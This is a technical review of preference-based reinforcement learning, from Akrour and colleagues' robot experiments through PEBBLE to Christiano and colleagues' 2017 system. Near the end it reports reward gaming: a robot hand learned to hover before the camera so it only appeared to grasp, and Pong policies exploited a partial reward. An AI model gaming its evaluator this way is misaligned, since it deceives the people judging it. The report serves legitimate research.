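In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train swarms of small robots. The designer of a swarm knows what the group should achieve but not what each robot should do, so cannot write a reward for one robot or demonstrate its behaviour. Simulating a large swarm is also slow and inaccurate. In their method, the robot shows a behaviour, an expert ranks it among the earlier ones, and a ranking SVM fits a utility to the ranking. The robot then tries out new policies by itself and uses the utility to choose the next one to show.

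The robot builds its own features. Each reading from its eight infrared sensors and two motors either joins a nearby cluster of earlier readings or starts a new one. The features of a run are the fractions of time the robot spends in each cluster. This requires no knowledge of the task, but the number of clusters grows exponentially as they become finer.

In the main experiment, a robot had to reach the far end of a maze. Its policy was a neural network with 121 weights. Between demonstrations, an evolution strategy tried ten batches of seven policies, and the robot scored all 70 with the fitted utility. It reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 when the expert ranked every candidate. In a second task, where two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, using the utility reduced the number of demonstrations by a factor of about ten.

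Akrour and colleagues also tried fitting the utility directly to the network's 121 weights, but this didn't reduce the expert's work compared with ranking every candidate. Similar weights don't imply similar behaviour, because a small change to one weight can make a robot turn left instead of right at the first wall and spend the rest of the run somewhere else.

A program acted as the judge in both tasks. In the maze, it checked which run got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. In the arena, it counted how many small squares of floor the robots explored while close together. Each demonstration also took more than one comparison, because the expert had to place it in the full ranking. Even an efficient expert, who started from the middle of the ranking and halved the remaining range each time, could need about 170 comparisons to rank 39 behaviours.

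### Choosing the next behaviour to show

A fitted utility gives no weight to clusters that the robot has never visited in a demonstration, so a robot that only maximised it would have no reason to explore them. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues added a diversity bonus. Let a be the number of clusters that only the new behaviour visits, b the number that only an earlier behaviour visits, and c the number that both visit. The difference between the two behaviours is

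Δ = (a + b − c) / (√(a + c) × √(b + c))

The difference between two behaviours is −1 if they visit exactly the same clusters, and 2 if they visit the same number of clusters but share none. The bonus is the difference from the most similar earlier behaviour, multiplied by a weight that rises after an improvement and falls after a failure.

The bonus rewards any new behaviour, whether or not the judge might like it. On a grid of only 16 squares, a search for novelty alone found an optimal behaviour after about 20 demonstrations, compared with 30 for the preference-based method. The same search did badly in the maze, where far more behaviours were possible.

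Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced the bonus with the expected utility of selection. (The later summarisation paper reused the acronym.) Many weight vectors w usually fit the answers so far. For each of them, take the higher of two utilities, that of the candidate trajectory τ and that of the best trajectory so far, τ*, and then average:

EUS(τ) = E_w[ max( w·ψ(τ), w·ψ(τ*) ) ]

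The expected utility of selection takes a maximum because the person will keep the better of the two trajectories. Suppose that two weight vectors are equally plausible and that the best trajectory so far scores 5 under both. A cautious candidate that scores 5.5 under both has an expected utility of selection of 5.5. A risky one that scores 9 under the first and 1 under the second has an expected utility of selection of (9 + 5)/2 = 7, even though its average utility is only 5, because the person will keep the old trajectory if the second weight vector is right. The risky candidate is therefore the better one to show, and the person's choice will also show which weight vector is right.

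Choosing questions only by how uncertain the algorithm is about the answer can lead it to ask about bad trajectories. Two terrible trajectories might score 1 and 0 under the first weights and 0 and 1 under the second. Comparing them would settle which weights are right just as well, but the person would be left with a terrible trajectory. In 2014, Daniel and colleagues used uncertainty to decide which of a robot's attempts a person should rate, though they collected numerical ratings rather than comparisons. In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, a set of slides looking back on the field, Akrour (2024) criticises selection by disagreement alone as too exploratory, since a learner can find what the user likes best without an accurate utility for everything else.

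Averaging over every weight vector that fits the answers would take too long, so Akrour and colleagues approximate the average by fitting the ranking SVM twice, once as if the candidate had won and once as if it had lost. Each fit supplies the utility for its case. The algorithm gives more weight to the case that the SVM can fit more easily alongside the old answers, since that outcome is more likely. In an artificial test, the approximation worked nearly as well as averaging over 10,000 weight vectors, which took much more computation. Its advantage over asking random questions shrank as the number of features rose from 10 to 100.

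The expert now only had to say whether each new trajectory was better than the best one so far. Akrour and colleagues tested the method on the underpowered car and on a version of the chemotherapy problem that lasted 12 months and allowed any dose. The policies were neural networks with 37 and 397 weights. On both tasks, about 15 answers were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had received an expert demonstration at the start. A general-purpose evolution strategy was still far behind at that point.

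A program again gave the answers, and for chemotherapy it chose the treatment with the lower sum of final tumour size and toxicity. Fürnkranz and colleagues had left many treatments incomparable to avoid fixing how much toxicity to accept for a smaller tumour. Using the sum gave every pair of treatments a definite order, which suits a method that fits a single utility function. Fifteen answers might not be enough for a doctor who weighs the two harms differently from patient to patient.

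### Allowing for a fallible user

The 2012 method assumed that some weight vector would agree with every answer. That is plausible with 15 answers and many more features, but a single wrong answer can still exclude the right weights. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag therefore modelled wrong answers caused by the expert making a mistake or losing interest. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, they also tried the expected utility of selection with a human expert and a small physical robot, the e-puck.

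Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, give the fullest version of the noise model. If the gap d between two trajectories is larger than some threshold δ, the user always answers correctly. Within the threshold, the chance of choosing the first trajectory rises in a straight line from 0 at d = −δ to 1 at d = δ. Nobody knows δ, and it may change from one answer to the next, so they treat it as equally likely to be anything between 0 and a maximum M. Averaging over these values gives

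P(1 beats 2) = ½ + (d / 2M) × (1 + log(M / |d|))

for gaps no larger than M. With M = 1, a gap of 0.25 gives the better trajectory an 80% chance of winning. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1, which settles the scale, and multiply these probabilities over all the answers to find how plausible each weight vector is. A gap above M makes the answer certain, so one answer in the wrong direction still excludes a weight vector completely, and the designer has to choose M generously.

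When M was set too high in simulations, the program overestimated how error-prone the simulated user was, and that user unexpectedly made more mistakes. People are most likely to err when two behaviours are about equally good or equally bad. A program that gives the answers too little weight learns slowly and keeps showing poor behaviours, which are hard to tell apart.

With simulated users, the method needed 2 answers to balance the pole, 15 to keep the bicycle upright and 30 to solve a grid of 25 squares. Wilson and colleagues had needed about 15 queries for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. The comparison overstates the newer method's advantage on the pole task. The newer method already had 33,000 recorded transitions to learn the physics from, and it described each run by the time spent near nine chosen combinations of angle and speed. One of these was close to perfect balance, so the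 method needed the two answers only to identify that feature as the one that mattered.

Akrour and colleagues also trained a Nao humanoid robot to reach postures such as a raised hand. Training took an average of 10 answers with 13 possible states and 24 with 20 states, over five runs. They don't say whether a person or a program judged the robot.

The features measured time spent in states, so the fitted weights could serve as a reward for each state. This let Akrour and colleagues use policy iteration, a standard algorithm that alternates between estimating values and choosing better actions, on the grid and the pole. On the bicycle, a version of the same algorithm failed to produce a decent controller from the fitted utility, so they went back to an evolution strategy, which searched over a network's 210 weights. Standard algorithms can use a per-step utility, but they may fail when the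 reward is only approximately right.

### A bottle handover and a learner without a model

In 2015, Kupcsik and colleagues had people judge a physical robot. As Wirth and colleagues describe the experiment, an arm with seven joints and a three-fingered hand passed a bottle to someone who was sitting, walking or running. The robot had to adjust its path and the stiffness of its arm to make the handover comfortable. The recipient compared handovers and could also rate them from 1 to 10.

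Their utility function scored the policy's parameters directly, together with a description of the situation. It used a Gaussian process, which predicts the utility of a new parameter setting from those of similar settings and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. Scoring parameters directly had failed for the maze robot, whose network had 121 weights, but it was reasonable here because the policy had only a few parameters and similar settings presumably gave similar movements. It also saved robot time, because the algorithm could evaluate a new setting with the Gaussian process instead of moving the arm.

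On average over five trials, the handovers improved steadily and levelled off after about 80 policy updates. Wirth and colleagues point out that it is unclear how many preferences this took or how far the result was from the best possible policy. They also doubt that the method would suit policies with many parameters, because a Gaussian process then needs a lot of data and computation.

*Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) combined a per-step utility with a policy update that needs no model of the environment. Earlier preference-based methods for continuous control required a known model or an estimate of one. The algorithm keeps many plausible utilities, estimates the value of actions from their average, and updates the policy with relative entropy policy search, an optimiser that limits how much the policy can change in each update.

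To allow for utilities that aren't linear in the original state, they used features that measure how similar a step is to steps seen before. They computed these similarities for each step before summing, so the total still behaves like a return. This also lets the algorithm reuse recorded steps when it updates the policy.

For each question, the algorithm selected the trajectory with the highest expected utility from those the current policy had just produced, and the judge compared it with the best trajectory so far. Variety came from the policy's randomness, which the limit on each update helped to preserve. Wirth argues that this undirected exploration scales better to high-dimensional problems than searching for informative questions.

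The algorithm also made a preference query after each policy update, whereas *Programming by Feedback* fully optimised its policy between queries. Full optimisation keeps the number of queries low, but early on it may waste thousands of trajectories on a utility function that is mostly wrong. Wirth and colleagues report that their method compared favourably with the best earlier methods and learned from few preferences.

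### Limits around 2016

The survey by Wirth and colleagues reports that typical methods of the time needed between 5 and 40 preferences on the standard toy problems. So few were enough because someone had usually reduced the problem to a handful of features, or because the task had only a few states. Good features require expert knowledge of the task, which is part of what comparisons were supposed to replace. Similarity-based features avoid some of this work but require a lot of computation in large state spaces.

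The policies were also small. Methods that search directly over a policy's parameters usually handled fewer than a hundred, and the chemotherapy policy, with 397 weights, was an exception. None of these systems learned to act from raw camera images.

The judges were mostly programs that used a hidden numerical return. These programs have a consistent utility by construction, so the tests couldn't show how well one utility describes a real person. The largest body of human judgements came from annotated chess games, which Wirth and Fürnkranz used in 2012 and 2015 to learn a utility for positions. Play based on the learned utility came close to the strength of a good hand-written evaluation function, but the best results required 2.12 million preferences for a utility with only 15 features. Those preferences came from existing annotations, so the algorithm couldn't request the ones it needed.

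Christiano and colleagues used a neural network as the utility function, which removed the need for hand-made features but required several hundred comparisons or more per task. In 2024, Akrour still considered that number unrealistic for a single user, and noted that most research continued to rely on simulated users, although little is known about how closely they resemble real ones.

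## Choosing a policy optimiser for a reward that keeps changing

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train a policy on a reward model that scores every step. But each time the model is refit to include new comparisons, those scores change, even for behaviour the policy has already learned from. Some algorithms work much better than others when rewards change this way.

### Why old rewards mislead

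Suppose a simulated robot can crawl or try to stand. An early reward model, fitted to clips of a robot that mostly lay on the floor, gives 1 for each step of crawling and 0.2 for each step of trying to stand. After more comparisons, the refitted model gives 0.1 for crawling and 0.5 for trying to stand.

An off-policy algorithm stores past steps in a replay buffer, each with the reward it earned at the time, and trains a value network on random samples from the buffer. Suppose refitting the reward model lowers the reward for crawling from 1 to 0.1 and raises the reward for trying to stand from 0.2 to 0.5. If 90% of the stored steps predate the refit, the network learns an average reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 for crawling and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23 for trying to stand. The robot therefore keeps crawling, even though the current reward model gives trying to stand five times the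 reward of crawling.

An on-policy algorithm runs the current policy, scores the new behaviour with the current reward model, updates the policy and discards the data. In REINFORCE, this means that after the reward model is refitted, R(τ) contains no rewards from the old model. If the new model rewards standing, the average update immediately favours it, provided the policy still sometimes tries to stand.

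Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradients because they wanted "methods which are robust to changes in the reward function". They cited imitation learning, where policy gradients had already worked with a changing reward. But they didn't test this choice. Their ablation experiments removed parts such as the ensemble of reward models, but never replaced the optimiser with an off-policy one.

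### The precedent in imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a policy to imitate an expert without first working out what reward the expert was pursuing. A second network, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the learner and not the expert. Its training maximises

(average of log D(s, a) over the learner's steps) + (average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the expert's steps)

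Training the policy lowers the first term, so −log D acts as its reward. A step gets a reward of 0.11 when the discriminator confidently classifies it as the learner's (D = 0.9), and 0.69 when the discriminator can't distinguish its source (D = 0.5).

According to the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021), the algorithm alternates between updating the two networks. The current policy produces trajectories, the discriminator takes a gradient step to separate them from the expert's, and the policy takes a gradient step on the new scores, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The same action can therefore earn a different reward in every round. If the policy comes to match the expert, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 everywhere.

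Ho and Ermon's method is only a partial precedent for learning from comparisons. Its discriminator automatically gets as many correct labels as it needs, because the program records which steps came from the expert. A reward model depends on a limited number of human answers, and it can stay wrong for a long time about behaviour that nobody has compared. The method is therefore good evidence that a policy gradient can follow a changing reward, but weaker evidence that it can recover after following a wrong one for a while.

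### Limiting how far one update can go

Policy gradients had their own problem with large networks, because the gradient gives a direction but not a safe step size. An on-policy learner that steps too far collects its next batch of data with a damaged policy. A fixed step size doesn't solve this, because equal changes in the parameters can cause very different changes in behaviour. In the policy with a single logit z, raising z from 0 to 1 raises the probability of action A from 50% to 73%, while raising z from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

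Kakade's natural gradient, from 2001, measures distance by the change in the action probabilities:

Δθ = α F⁻¹ ∇J(θ), where F = average of ∇log π(a | s; θ) ∇log π(a | s; θ)ᵀ

The Fisher information matrix F is large in directions where a small parameter change alters the probabilities a lot. Multiplying by its inverse shortens the step in those directions and lengthens it in the others.

For a single logit, F is p(1 − p). Suppose z has risen to 4 and a refit of the reward then makes B better than A by 1. The ordinary gradient is −p(1 − p), or about −0.018 at z = 4, and with a step size of 0.1 the policy needs more than 600 updates to return to even odds. Dividing by F leaves −1, so the natural gradient needs only 40 updates. These figures assume exact gradients. In practice, the policy would also have to sample B often enough for the gradient estimates to reflect the change.

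Peters and colleagues set an explicit limit on each update in 2010 with relative entropy policy search, the optimiser that Wirth and colleagues later combined with a per-step utility. It searches for the distribution p over states and actions that has the highest average reward while staying close to the distribution q that the old policy produced. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) under p, which is zero when the two are identical. The solution reweights the old behaviour:

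p(s, a) ∝ q(s, a) × exp(A(s, a) / η)

Here A is an estimate of the advantage, and a tighter limit on the divergence gives a larger η. With η = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to an action with an advantage of 0. With η = 10, it becomes only 1.1 times as likely.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, made a similar limit practical for neural networks. Their algorithm, TRPO, solves this problem at each update:

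maximise the average of ρ × A(s, a), where ρ = π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

subject to: average KL divergence between π_old and π ≤ δ

The ratio ρ corrects for using data from the old policy. For a network with 100,000 parameters, F would have ten billion entries, so TRPO computes only its products with vectors. It then shortens the resulting step until the divergence is within the limit and the objective has improved. With δ = 0.01, an action with a probability of 50% can rise to about 57% in one update.

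### What clipping does

TRPO's constraint makes each update expensive and, according to *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024), hard to apply to large-scale tasks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a change to the objective that ordinary gradient methods can handle. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

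where the clip function moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. Suppose an action's probability has risen from 20% to 30%, a ratio of 1.5, and the clip range ε is 0.2:

| | Advantage of +2 | Advantage of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclipped term, 1.5 × A | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| Clipped term, 1.2 × A | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| Smaller of the two | 2.4 | −3.0 |
| Effect on the action's probability | none | pushes it down |

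When the advantage is positive, the update has already raised the action's probability far enough. The objective stays at 2.4 however much further the ratio rises, so its gradient is zero. When the advantage is negative, the action has become more likely although it was worse than average. The minimum then selects the unclipped term, whose gradient pushes the probability back down. If PPO used only the clipped term, the gradient would be zero here too and wouldn't correct the mistake.

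Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio out of the range, but the ratio can still pass 1.2 because updates for other actions and states change the same parameters. On the first pass through a batch, every ratio is 1, so PPO's gradient is the ordinary advantage-weighted one. Clipping begins to matter when PPO reuses the batch for further passes, which lets it learn more from each run before the data goes stale.

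### Where old rewards survive in on-policy methods

All these objectives need an estimate of the advantage. Observed returns are noisy, while a value network gives steadier estimates that may be wrong. Generalised advantage estimation, from another paper by Schulman and colleagues, mixes the two. It starts from the same one-step error as the prosthesis controller, δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and adds up the errors that follow:

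Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the advantage estimate uses one observed reward and relies on the value network for the rest. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the full observed return minus V(sₜ). The value network is then only a baseline, so even a badly outdated one adds noise without biasing the gradient. With a smaller λ, the estimate still includes outdated values of later states, which can bias it.

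Advantage actor-critic, which Mnih and colleagues published in 2016, uses a few observed rewards followed by one value estimate. Their original version, A3C, has several workers play their own copies of a game and update shared parameters without waiting for one another. In the synchronous version, A2C, the workers update together. With many games running at once, each batch contains varied situations, which is part of what a replay buffer provides. Christiano and colleagues used A2C for Atari games with 16 workers and five steps per update, so each update used only the latest 80 decisions. For simulated robots they used TRPO. (PPO came out about a month after their paper.)

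Fresh behaviour doesn't completely remove the influence of old rewards, because the value network learned many of its estimates under earlier versions of the reward. With five observed rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, the network estimates all of the return after the fifth step. If every step earned the same reward, that would be 0.99⁵, or 95%, of the estimated return. With the TRPO settings, λ = 0.97 and a discount factor of 0.995, the share for a long run would be about 86%. On-policy training reduces the influence of old rewards over time because every new batch trains the network on current rewards only.

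### When exploration, scale or values go wrong

A policy can stop exploring before the reward has settled. If the robot always crawls, it never produces a clip of standing for people to compare, and even a corrected reward has no examples of standing to reinforce. Christiano and colleagues noted that TRPO relies on its trust region to keep the policy exploring, which may not be enough when the reward changes. The usual remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the objective. The bonus is β times the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ π log π, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. This was the only TRPO setting they adjusted, with β set to 0.001 on one robot task and 0.01 on the others. On Atari, they also trained the reward model before the policy started learning, to reduce the risk of irreversibly learning a bad policy from meaningless scores.

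The reward's scale can also drift between refits, since comparisons don't fix it. This affects exploration as well as step size. In the two-action policy, the logit that best balances reward and entropy is z = g/β, where g is the reward gap between the actions. With g = 0.05 and β = 0.01, z is 5 and the policy takes the worse action 0.7% of the time. If a refit triples all the rewards, z becomes 15 and the worse action's probability drops to about 3 in 10 million, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

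Christiano and colleagues prevented this by normalising the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, uses an output function that keeps each predicted reward between −1 and 1. TRPO's step size is less sensitive to the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every advantage by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best within the KL limit.

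A lagging value network is harder to spot. After a refit, an action can look better than average only because the network still predicts the old, lower rewards. Designers can train the network more after each refit, or use a larger λ so that the estimate relies more on observed rewards. When the reward changes completely, they can retrain the network from scratch. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, did this when they switched a simulated robot arm from a reward for exploring to one learned from preferences. Some later methods for language models avoid the lag by not using a value network.

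### Testing whether the data has to be fresh

The argument for on-policy methods assumes that stored experience keeps its old rewards. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) dropped that assumption by recomputing the reward of every step in the buffer whenever the reward model changed. A stored step consists of a state, an action, the next state and a reward, and only the reward goes out of date, because the physics stays the same. Recomputing it takes some computation but no human answers or new simulation. In the crawling example, the stored rewards would change to 0.1 and 0.5 immediately, though the value network would still need some training to reflect them.

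Their policy optimiser was soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that trains a network Q to match

r + γ ( Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) )

where the program draws a′ from the current policy. The log term is a bonus for unlikely actions, so it plays the part of an entropy bonus. SAC then adjusts the policy to choose actions with a high Q while keeping them varied. It can use the same stored step many times, whereas an on-policy method discards it after one batch.

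PEBBLE also changed how training starts. Lee and colleagues had the robot explore for the first 10,000 steps, with a reward for reaching states far from those it had already visited. They began the comparisons only after this phase, to avoid using them on near-random movement.

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with their own PPO-based version of Christiano and colleagues' method. They ran each method ten times, with a program judging pairs of clips by the task's true reward. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons performed as well as SAC trained directly on the true reward. The PPO version fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, with either 1,400 or 2,100 comparisons. Because each method was measured against its own optimiser, any general advantage of SAC over PPO can't fully explain the result. PEBBLE also matched SAC and beat the PPO version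 on each of six robot-arm tasks.

Relabelling alone substantially improved performance on a four-legged walking task, and adding an initial exploration phase improved it further. The main comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimiser, because PEBBLE also differed from the PPO version in its exploration phase and choice of questions. When Lee and colleagues gave the PPO version the same exploration phase, it improved on two of the three walking and running tasks.

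They also judged the behaviour themselves and taught the one-legged Hopper robot to backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. These demonstrations were not a controlled experiment, but they suggest that much of the human feedback needed earlier was due to the training method.

The B-Pref benchmark made a fairer comparison later in 2021. Both methods now had an exploration phase and chose their questions by disagreement among reward models. Lee and colleagues tested them on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, again with ten runs each. They used six simulated judges. One always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and the others each had one added feature:

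- choosing at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model;
- giving the wrong answer 10% of the time;
- skipping pairs in which neither clip was any good;
- calling close pairs equal;
- giving more weight to the end of a clip.

PEBBLE outperformed the PPO version in most environments, and by a large margin on the robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did badly when the judge gave wrong answers. Relabelling can't help with that, because it updates the rewards of old steps to match the reward model but doesn't improve the model.

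The PPO version ran with no entropy bonus and a clip range of 0.4, twice the value in the worked example. Christiano and colleagues had considered the entropy bonus the only setting that needed adjusting for a changing reward. Lee and colleagues say they tuned every method separately for each environment, so zero may have been the best entropy bonus they found. But an on-policy method with more exploration might have done better. The two papers also share three authors. Still, they are good evidence that a changing reward doesn't rule out off-policy learning in simulated control, provided the stored rewards are updated as the reward changes.

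Some more recent control studies use PPO, as in Zhang and Ying's 2025 baseline, and others use SAC. In 2026, Katkuri and colleagues trained robot-arm policies with SAC and relabelled the buffer after every reward update, while a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, judged the results. On opening a drawer, their best learned reward gave a 92% success rate, against 86% for a baseline with access to the true reward. The best learned rewards reached 54% on closing a door, against 100% for the baseline, and 45% on pressing a button, against 88%. Relabelling didn't close the gap on every task, although mistakes by the vision-language model may account for much of the shortfall.

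In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also used PEBBLE's combination of reward learning and SAC. Their system carries preferences from earlier tasks over to a new one, where it generates its own comparison labels and keeps adjusting the reward during training. They describe the approach as compatible with other optimisers, but neither 2026 study tested an on-policy alternative. Katkuri and colleagues chose SAC partly to compare their results directly with earlier work.

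## Running all the steps together: the 2017 deep learning system

Christiano and colleagues combined these steps in a system that could learn from game images and from people who knew nothing about its algorithm. It trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward network that predicts a reward r̂(o, a) from an observation o and an action a. For Atari games, the reward network takes the last four screens and ignores the action. Training does not use the task's own reward. Christiano and colleagues describe this approach as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it.

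### Three processes at once

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, the reward network scores every step, and a policy gradient algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. A selection program cuts short clips from the resulting trajectories and sends pairs of them to a person.
3. The reward network trains on the answers collected so far, and its new version replaces the old one in the first process.

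The processes run without waiting for one another, which matters because a simulator produces behaviour much faster than a person can judge it. According to OpenAI, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while someone spent less than an hour judging backflips.

The system collects human comparisons most often at the start of training and less often later. For robots, a quarter of the comparisons use clips of the untrained policy, and the rate of new comparisons halves by the time the policy has taken two million steps. For Atari, the first 500 comparisons use clips of the untrained policy, and by the end of training the rate is about an eleventh of what it was at the start. The early comparisons give the policy a usable reward, and the later ones cover behaviour that only appears as the policy improves. The Atari reward network also trains on only the latest 3,000 comparisons,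 so that new ones carry enough weight.

Christiano and colleagues tried to keep the simulators from revealing the task. If a run ends whenever the robot falls over, the learner gets information about the goal that no person supplied, so they gave all runs the same length. With equal lengths, adding a constant to the reward at every step also doesn't change which behavior is best. In the games, they blacked out the score because a network could have learned to read it.

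### What the person sees

The person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". Robot clips last 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and Atari clips last 25 steps. Contractors did most of the judging and took three to five seconds per pair. They played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

The contractors were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and were given a short guide for each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to choose the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, and use the centre's height to decide near-ties. They were therefore passing on a goal that somebody had already put into words. This is a fair test of whether comparisons can teach a deep network a goal, but following written criteria is easier than judging by taste.

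The two clips usually start from different states, because the system can't reset the simulator to a chosen state, so the judge may mistake a better start for better behaviour. Christiano and colleagues partly addressed this by telling contractors to ignore how the player had got into its situation. A player with one life left could still win the comparison, and a clip that began after the player's death counted as average play. The contractors probably didn't follow these instructions perfectly, but the results suggest they followed them well enough for these tasks.

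### Fitting the reward network

The system adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and applies the Bradley–Terry model to the two sums. This gives P̂(1 beats 2), the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1.

Each answer becomes a pair of numbers (μ₁, μ₂): (1, 0) if the person preferred clip 1, (0, 1) for clip 2, and (½, ½) for a tie. The system discards a "can't tell". The network then minimises

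loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P̂(1 beats 2) + μ₂ log P̂(2 beats 1) ]

summed over the recorded answers. A tie is useful information here, because its loss is lowest when the two sums are equal.

If the predicted rewards sum to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the model gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being chosen. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 71%. If the person chooses clip 1, the loss is −log 0.71, about 0.35. Training reduces this loss by raising the predicted rewards of the steps in clip 1 and lowering those of the steps in clip 2.

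The 10% correction matters little in this example but a lot when somebody presses the wrong key. If the sums are 10 and 0 and the answer is "clip 2", the loss without the correction is 10, and training would distort many other predictions to reduce it. With the correction, no answer has a predicted probability below 5%, so the loss can't exceed 3.0. The correction assumes that people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is, whereas under the plain Bradley–Terry model, mistakes disappear as the gap grows.

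A network can also memorise a few hundred answers instead of learning what they have in common. To detect this, the system holds back 37% of the answers and compares the loss on them with the loss on the training answers. It adjusts a penalty on large weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

The system trains several reward networks, usually three, each on its own random sample of the answers. It draws these samples with replacement, so each one repeats some answers and leaves others out. It then normalises each network's output separately and averages the results. Without normalisation, a network whose outputs were on a larger scale would dominate the average.

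The system also uses its three networks to choose which pairs of clips to ask about. The selection program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has every network predict the winner of each, and keeps the pairs whose predictions vary most. Suppose the networks give clip 1 a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning in one pair, and 50% each in another. The average is 50% for both pairs, but an answer about the first pair will show that at least one network is badly wrong, while the second pair may be a tie.

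### Simulated robots

The first tests used eight standard control tasks, including balancing a pendulum, reaching for a target with an arm, and making robots with different bodies run or swim. Each task has a known reward, so Christiano and colleagues could measure how much hiding it reduced performance. They compared training on 700 human answers with training on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. They also trained policies directly on the true reward.

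With 700 answers, the system nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, but its progress was less stable. With 1,400 answers from the program, it did slightly better than training on the true reward, even though the program based its answers only on that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward network assigns some reward to whatever usually comes before a high reward, so the policy gets guidance earlier.

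Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers did considerably better than the program's. The instructions put standing upright first, which was a helpful intermediate goal. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

The human results are less reliable than the others because each comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs. One of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the tasks.

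### Atari games

The seven Atari games were harder. The policy and the reward network both had to learn from images, and people gave 5,500 answers per game. With answers from the program, the results relative to training on the true reward were as follows:

| Game | Result with the program's answers |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, even with 3,300 answers |
| Seaquest, Q*bert | Eventually close, but slower |
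| Space Invaders, Breakout | Clear improvement, but never equal |
| Enduro | Little learning; the true reward was also difficult for this optimiser |

On most games, people's answers worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human answers had about the same effect as 3,300 from the program. Christiano and colleagues say the gap may be due to human error, disagreement between contractors, or bursts of labelling that concentrated too many answers on one stage of training. On Q*bert, the policy trained on people's answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

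In the driving game Enduro, however, the policy trained on the contractors' answers beat the one trained on the true reward. Players score points by overtaking cars, and a policy that steers at random rarely overtakes any, so it can learn almost nothing from the true reward. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car.

Each experiment with human answers took between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time. In an Atari run of 50 million steps, 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 steps, or about half a percent. Christiano and colleagues estimated that such a run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage. Because these costs are so close, asking fewer questions would no longer save much where anybody can answer them, but it would still matter a great deal where the answers had to come from an expert such as a surgeon.

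### Behaviours without a reward

The system was meant for tasks with no existing reward, so the researchers also taught it three new behaviours, judging the clips themselves. Hopper learned to repeat the backflip, landing upright each time. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, in less than an hour. In Enduro, a policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them. It did this much of the time, but did worse when the background changed.

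For comparison, OpenAI spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. The formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended on height, joint forces and backward movement. A robot trained on it did flip, but less elegantly than the one trained from human feedback. This comparison covers only one attempt at one task, and it relies on videos because nobody scored elegance.

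OpenAI also reported a failure in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The person judging couldn't see depth in the clip. Once somebody noticed the problem, adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue fixed it.

### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues next removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time. In these tests, they used the program to answer 700 questions per robot task and about 5,500 per game.

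Collecting all the answers at the start worked particularly badly. As a policy improves, it reaches situations that none of the early clips contained, where the reward network's predictions are unreliable. In Pong, the reward network sometimes captured only part of the game, so the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

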